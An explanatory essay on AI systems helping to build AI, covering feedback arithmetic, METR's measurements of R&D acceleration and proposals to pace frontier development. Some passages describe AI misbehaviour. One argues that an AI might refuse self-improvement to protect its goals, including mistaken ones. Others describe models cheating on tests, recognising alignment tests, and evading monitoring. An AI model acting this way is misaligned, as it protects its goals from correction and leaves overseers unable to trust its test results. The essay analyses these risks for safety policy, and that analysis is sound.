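An invariant, like a proof, covers only the properties that somebody specified. If developers require an agent to maintain its test scores and keep refusing malicious requests, it may still become less candid about its mistakes. When they notice, they can add a rule about candour and use archived versions to find out when the problem began. This works for faults that people can discover and survive, but it may come too late for a fault that first appears when a system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

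Small, harmless steps may also fail to reach the best designs. Fisher's argument for small steps applies only to random changes, and a rule against any loss would have blocked one lineage's route to EQU in Avida. A developer can avoid this problem by letting an experimental copy get worse for a while and testing it for acceptance only before it replaces the working version. PowerPlay and GOLEM allow large changes on similar terms. But a large change usually alters more properties that nobody thought to list than a small one does.

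The objection about competition is harder to answer, because a careful developer may lose to a rival that skips the checks. The integration experiment needed almost nine times as many comparisons, and a company that uses computing power for tests has less for training. Still, checking doesn't always slow progress, since TRUST finished slightly ahead of the greedy rule. But as in the airline comparison, competing companies are less likely to keep checks that mainly protect people other than their customers, unless the law requires them.

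### Why a system might choose caution

A system capable enough to understand these risks might limit its own changes. A change could damage its goals, and Omohundro (2008) points out that a change that broke the system would prevent it from ever pursuing them again.

The researcher Alexey Turchin divides self-improvement into levels, such as hardware, learning, code and goals. Changes at the lowest levels are the most dangerous because everything else depends on them. A system may also have to stop and restart to run new core code, and it might never restart, or the old and new versions might conflict. Turchin therefore expects an AI to change its lowest levels slowly and to gain most of its ability in safer ways, such as learning and acquiring more hardware. The total gain could still be large, because if the gains multiply, a threefold improvement at each of six levels makes a system 729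 times better. He concludes that even without recursion, many small improvements could add up to a mild form of superintelligence.

People fear advanced AI because it may be more capable than they are and want different things. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor, even one built from its own code, unless it knows how to give that successor its goals. An AI that doesn't know how may prefer not to build one.

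The argument applies only to an AI that has goals it wants to preserve, understands the danger and has some choice about whether to improve itself. Today, developers decide when to train a successor, and their models help when asked. Salib also recognises that the order in which abilities appear matters. An AI that can improve itself before it understands the danger may go ahead, and one that has learned to align its successors has much less reason to hold back.

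Such caution would protect mistaken goals as well, as it does in Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

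## How fast and how steadily AI is improving AI

In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that steady progress is the least likely outcome of self-improvement. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises his argument that a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (grow explosively) when someone applies it to itself. He thought that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

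His reason was that scientists accumulate knowledge and better instruments, but each generation starts with the same kind of brain as the last, which keeps the pace of ordinary progress fairly even. If a system improves the part that makes the improvements, each gain also changes the size of the next. The pace then stays even only if the growing difficulty of finding improvements almost exactly cancels the system's growing ability to find them.

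### The feedback arithmetic

Let *k* be the ratio of each gain to the one before, called *r* in the compiler example. If the first gain is 1 and *k* is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The total is very sensitive to *k* near 1. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total by a quarter, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it tenfold.

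Yudkowsky's two outcomes, stalling and exploding, apply to a system left to itself. A loop with a *k* of 0.9 would stall without outside input, but a laboratory whose researchers kept having ideas would get ten times as much progress from each idea as it would without the loop. Its progress could be both fast and steady.

The formula also leaves out time. If *k* is 1.1, the gains per cycle grow by about 46% in a year when a cycle takes three months, but twelvefold when it takes two weeks. The same *k* can therefore produce moderate or explosive growth, depending on how long each version takes to help build the next.

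The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate, replied that people have always used tools to make better tools, and that progress comes from many contributions that accumulate across the economy. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose group deliberately used its computing tools to build better ones. The group was very inventive but never got far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged, so the tools never improved the intelligence that was designing them.

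One public record of AI research fits Hanson's view much better. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 documented improvements had made training 33 times faster since May 2024, an average of about 4.4% per improvement. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

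But this leaves part of the dispute open, because Hanson could be right that progress comes from many small contributions and still be wrong about who will make them. Thousands of copies of one AI model could supply them, and a laboratory that owned the model would not need the rest of the economy for them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of AI improving AI is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over 11 weeks, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the methods and findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

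METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, and a point may not represent the same amount of ability at every level.

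METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, Anthropic would be improving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.7. If the whole effect came from a feedback loop that had already settled down, *k* would be about 0.4.

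The loop has probably not settled, because the newest models have had little time to influence their successors. The same doubling could also come from a tool that speeds up research once and then stops improving. To tell the two apart, researchers have to watch whether AI's contribution keeps growing. METR thinks this contribution has been growing, and found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

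The estimate may be too high. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration by April 2026 in three of the four measures it examined, and *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Feedback from AI research is therefore only one possible cause of a faster trend.

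Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were right for the tasks people had in mind, the company's overall speedup could be far smaller. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, all the work together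 gets done only about 1.85 times as fast, and the limit would be 2 times even if AI did its half instantly.

The number of lines of code has the same problem. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to correct for the work that isn't coding. He infers that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

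### OpenAI's loss and Google DeepMind's index

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a large body of text, then train it to be an assistant. Its pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts unseen text, and is the logarithm of the perplexity used in the model-collapse experiments. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the last model among 2.1.

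METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of the model and its training data, would suggest a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure is large partly because the earlier fall in loss was so small. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years before. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through post-training. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully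 to the design of its latest models.

Google DeepMind's figures looked steadier. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that an internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, with no significant speedup, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

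Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind then called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). A steady index does not rule this out, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep the same pace. His remark is an executive's judgement in an interview and is not backed by a measurement.

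Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curves on 4 December. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than public estimates had suggested. Better methods can therefore produce many of the gains people once expected only from bigger training runs, though Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, since experiments need it.

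Kaplan also compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's capability index. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A sevenfold speedup in reducing loss could therefore come with a much smaller speedup in improving ability, or a larger one.

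### What the loop consists of

At present, people choose a research problem, AI agents write most of the code and help run experiments, benchmarks show which changes worked, and people decide what goes into the next model. METR's sources at Anthropic said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, in a 2026 paper from the research institute RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*.

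Models are very good at some parts of this work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The gains are far smaller when people have already improved the code. METR gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun as it stood in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement distinguishable from noise. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1%, so they would have achieved roughly 4% on the same budget. Stronger models have appeared since, but the contrast with the 52-fold speedup shows how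 much a result depends on the room for improvement left in the code.

This loop is closest to selection with informed proposals, like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Researchers and models can give reasons why a change should help, but they can't reliably predict the result, so they try many changes and keep those that score well. Much of the progress also comes in small steps. Nobody proves that a new model will be better before training it. The self-editing agents were limited by a frozen language model, but the laboratories improve the model itself.

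These results don't cleanly test Yudkowsky's prediction, because people supply ideas and decisions in every cycle. But they are evidence against the claim that self-improvement must be very slow to work. In one year, Anthropic's models made about as much progress as would have taken two years at the old rate, and their average benchmark score did not collapse. We still don't know whether the pace would stay manageable without people involved. If people do a tenth of the work, the speedup can't exceed tenfold however fast the AI is, but that limit disappears if they do none of it.

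### Speed and goals

A capability index provides almost no information about models' goals. Two labs could have identical curves even if one lab's models stayed within their limits and the other's learned to cheat on tests. Cheating could even make the curve steeper if it went undetected.

Kaplan's post also gives results from automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The larger models did better, which is mildly encouraging about scale. But three of the four are different sizes from one family, so the scores don't measure drift from one generation of models to the next. Kaplan also cautions that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment with 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in which recent models were increasingly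 able to tell the two kinds apart, so a falling score may partly reflect a better ability to recognise alignment tests.

Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of major advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Faster research could help with alignment too, but he thinks progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to be fast enough to allow the full acceleration. Sarma and colleagues add that using AI to build AI creates its own danger, because research agents have an insider's access and anyone who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

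### Proposals to pace development

Several AI company leaders now want to tie the speed of development to confidence in safety. Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

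Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also game the measure, or shift effort to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can directly teach agents to chase scores. He prefers to combine capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies.

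In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (September 2026), argues that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He considers today's models capable enough to study, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to halt training. His plan starts with giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then moves to coordination among democratic countries and finally to global coordination.

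In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. He compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

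A fixed wait before each new model joins the loop would slow development only modestly at today's pace, but much more if the loop began to accelerate out of control. Suppose a generation takes six months and nothing else happens during a wait of 75 days. The laboratory would go from two generations a year to about 1.4. If automation cut a generation to two weeks, the same wait would reduce 26 generations a year to about four. However, the wait doesn't limit how much more capable each new model is, and 75 days may be too short to find a hidden fault.

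Any threshold also needs numbers that outsiders can verify. Sarma and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much improvement comes from AI's ideas. Jackson, of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The distinction could depend on who sets the research agenda and who approves changes, and loss and benchmark scores do not show either.

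### Competition and doubt

Competition makes any voluntary slowdown fragile. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had said earlier in the year that it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. He may therefore be unwilling to adopt the pace he considers safe for alignment.

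Others distrust the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that the leading companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. He also complains that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulator trustworthy. Embedded evaluators would help answer Karpf's objection if they could publish what they found, but METR's redacted report shows that a company may let them say very little.

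Sceptics of rapid self-improvement doubt that the danger is so close. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam replies that such tests favour tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing only much shorter tasks in real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the best-known forecasts implied. METR itself found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

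Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend a benchmark curve, but it does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, which already allows for people doing much of the work. It also weakens one objection to a waiting period. If messy work keeps people involved and generations long for years, a rule that becomes severe only when generations take weeks would burden the laboratories relatively little.
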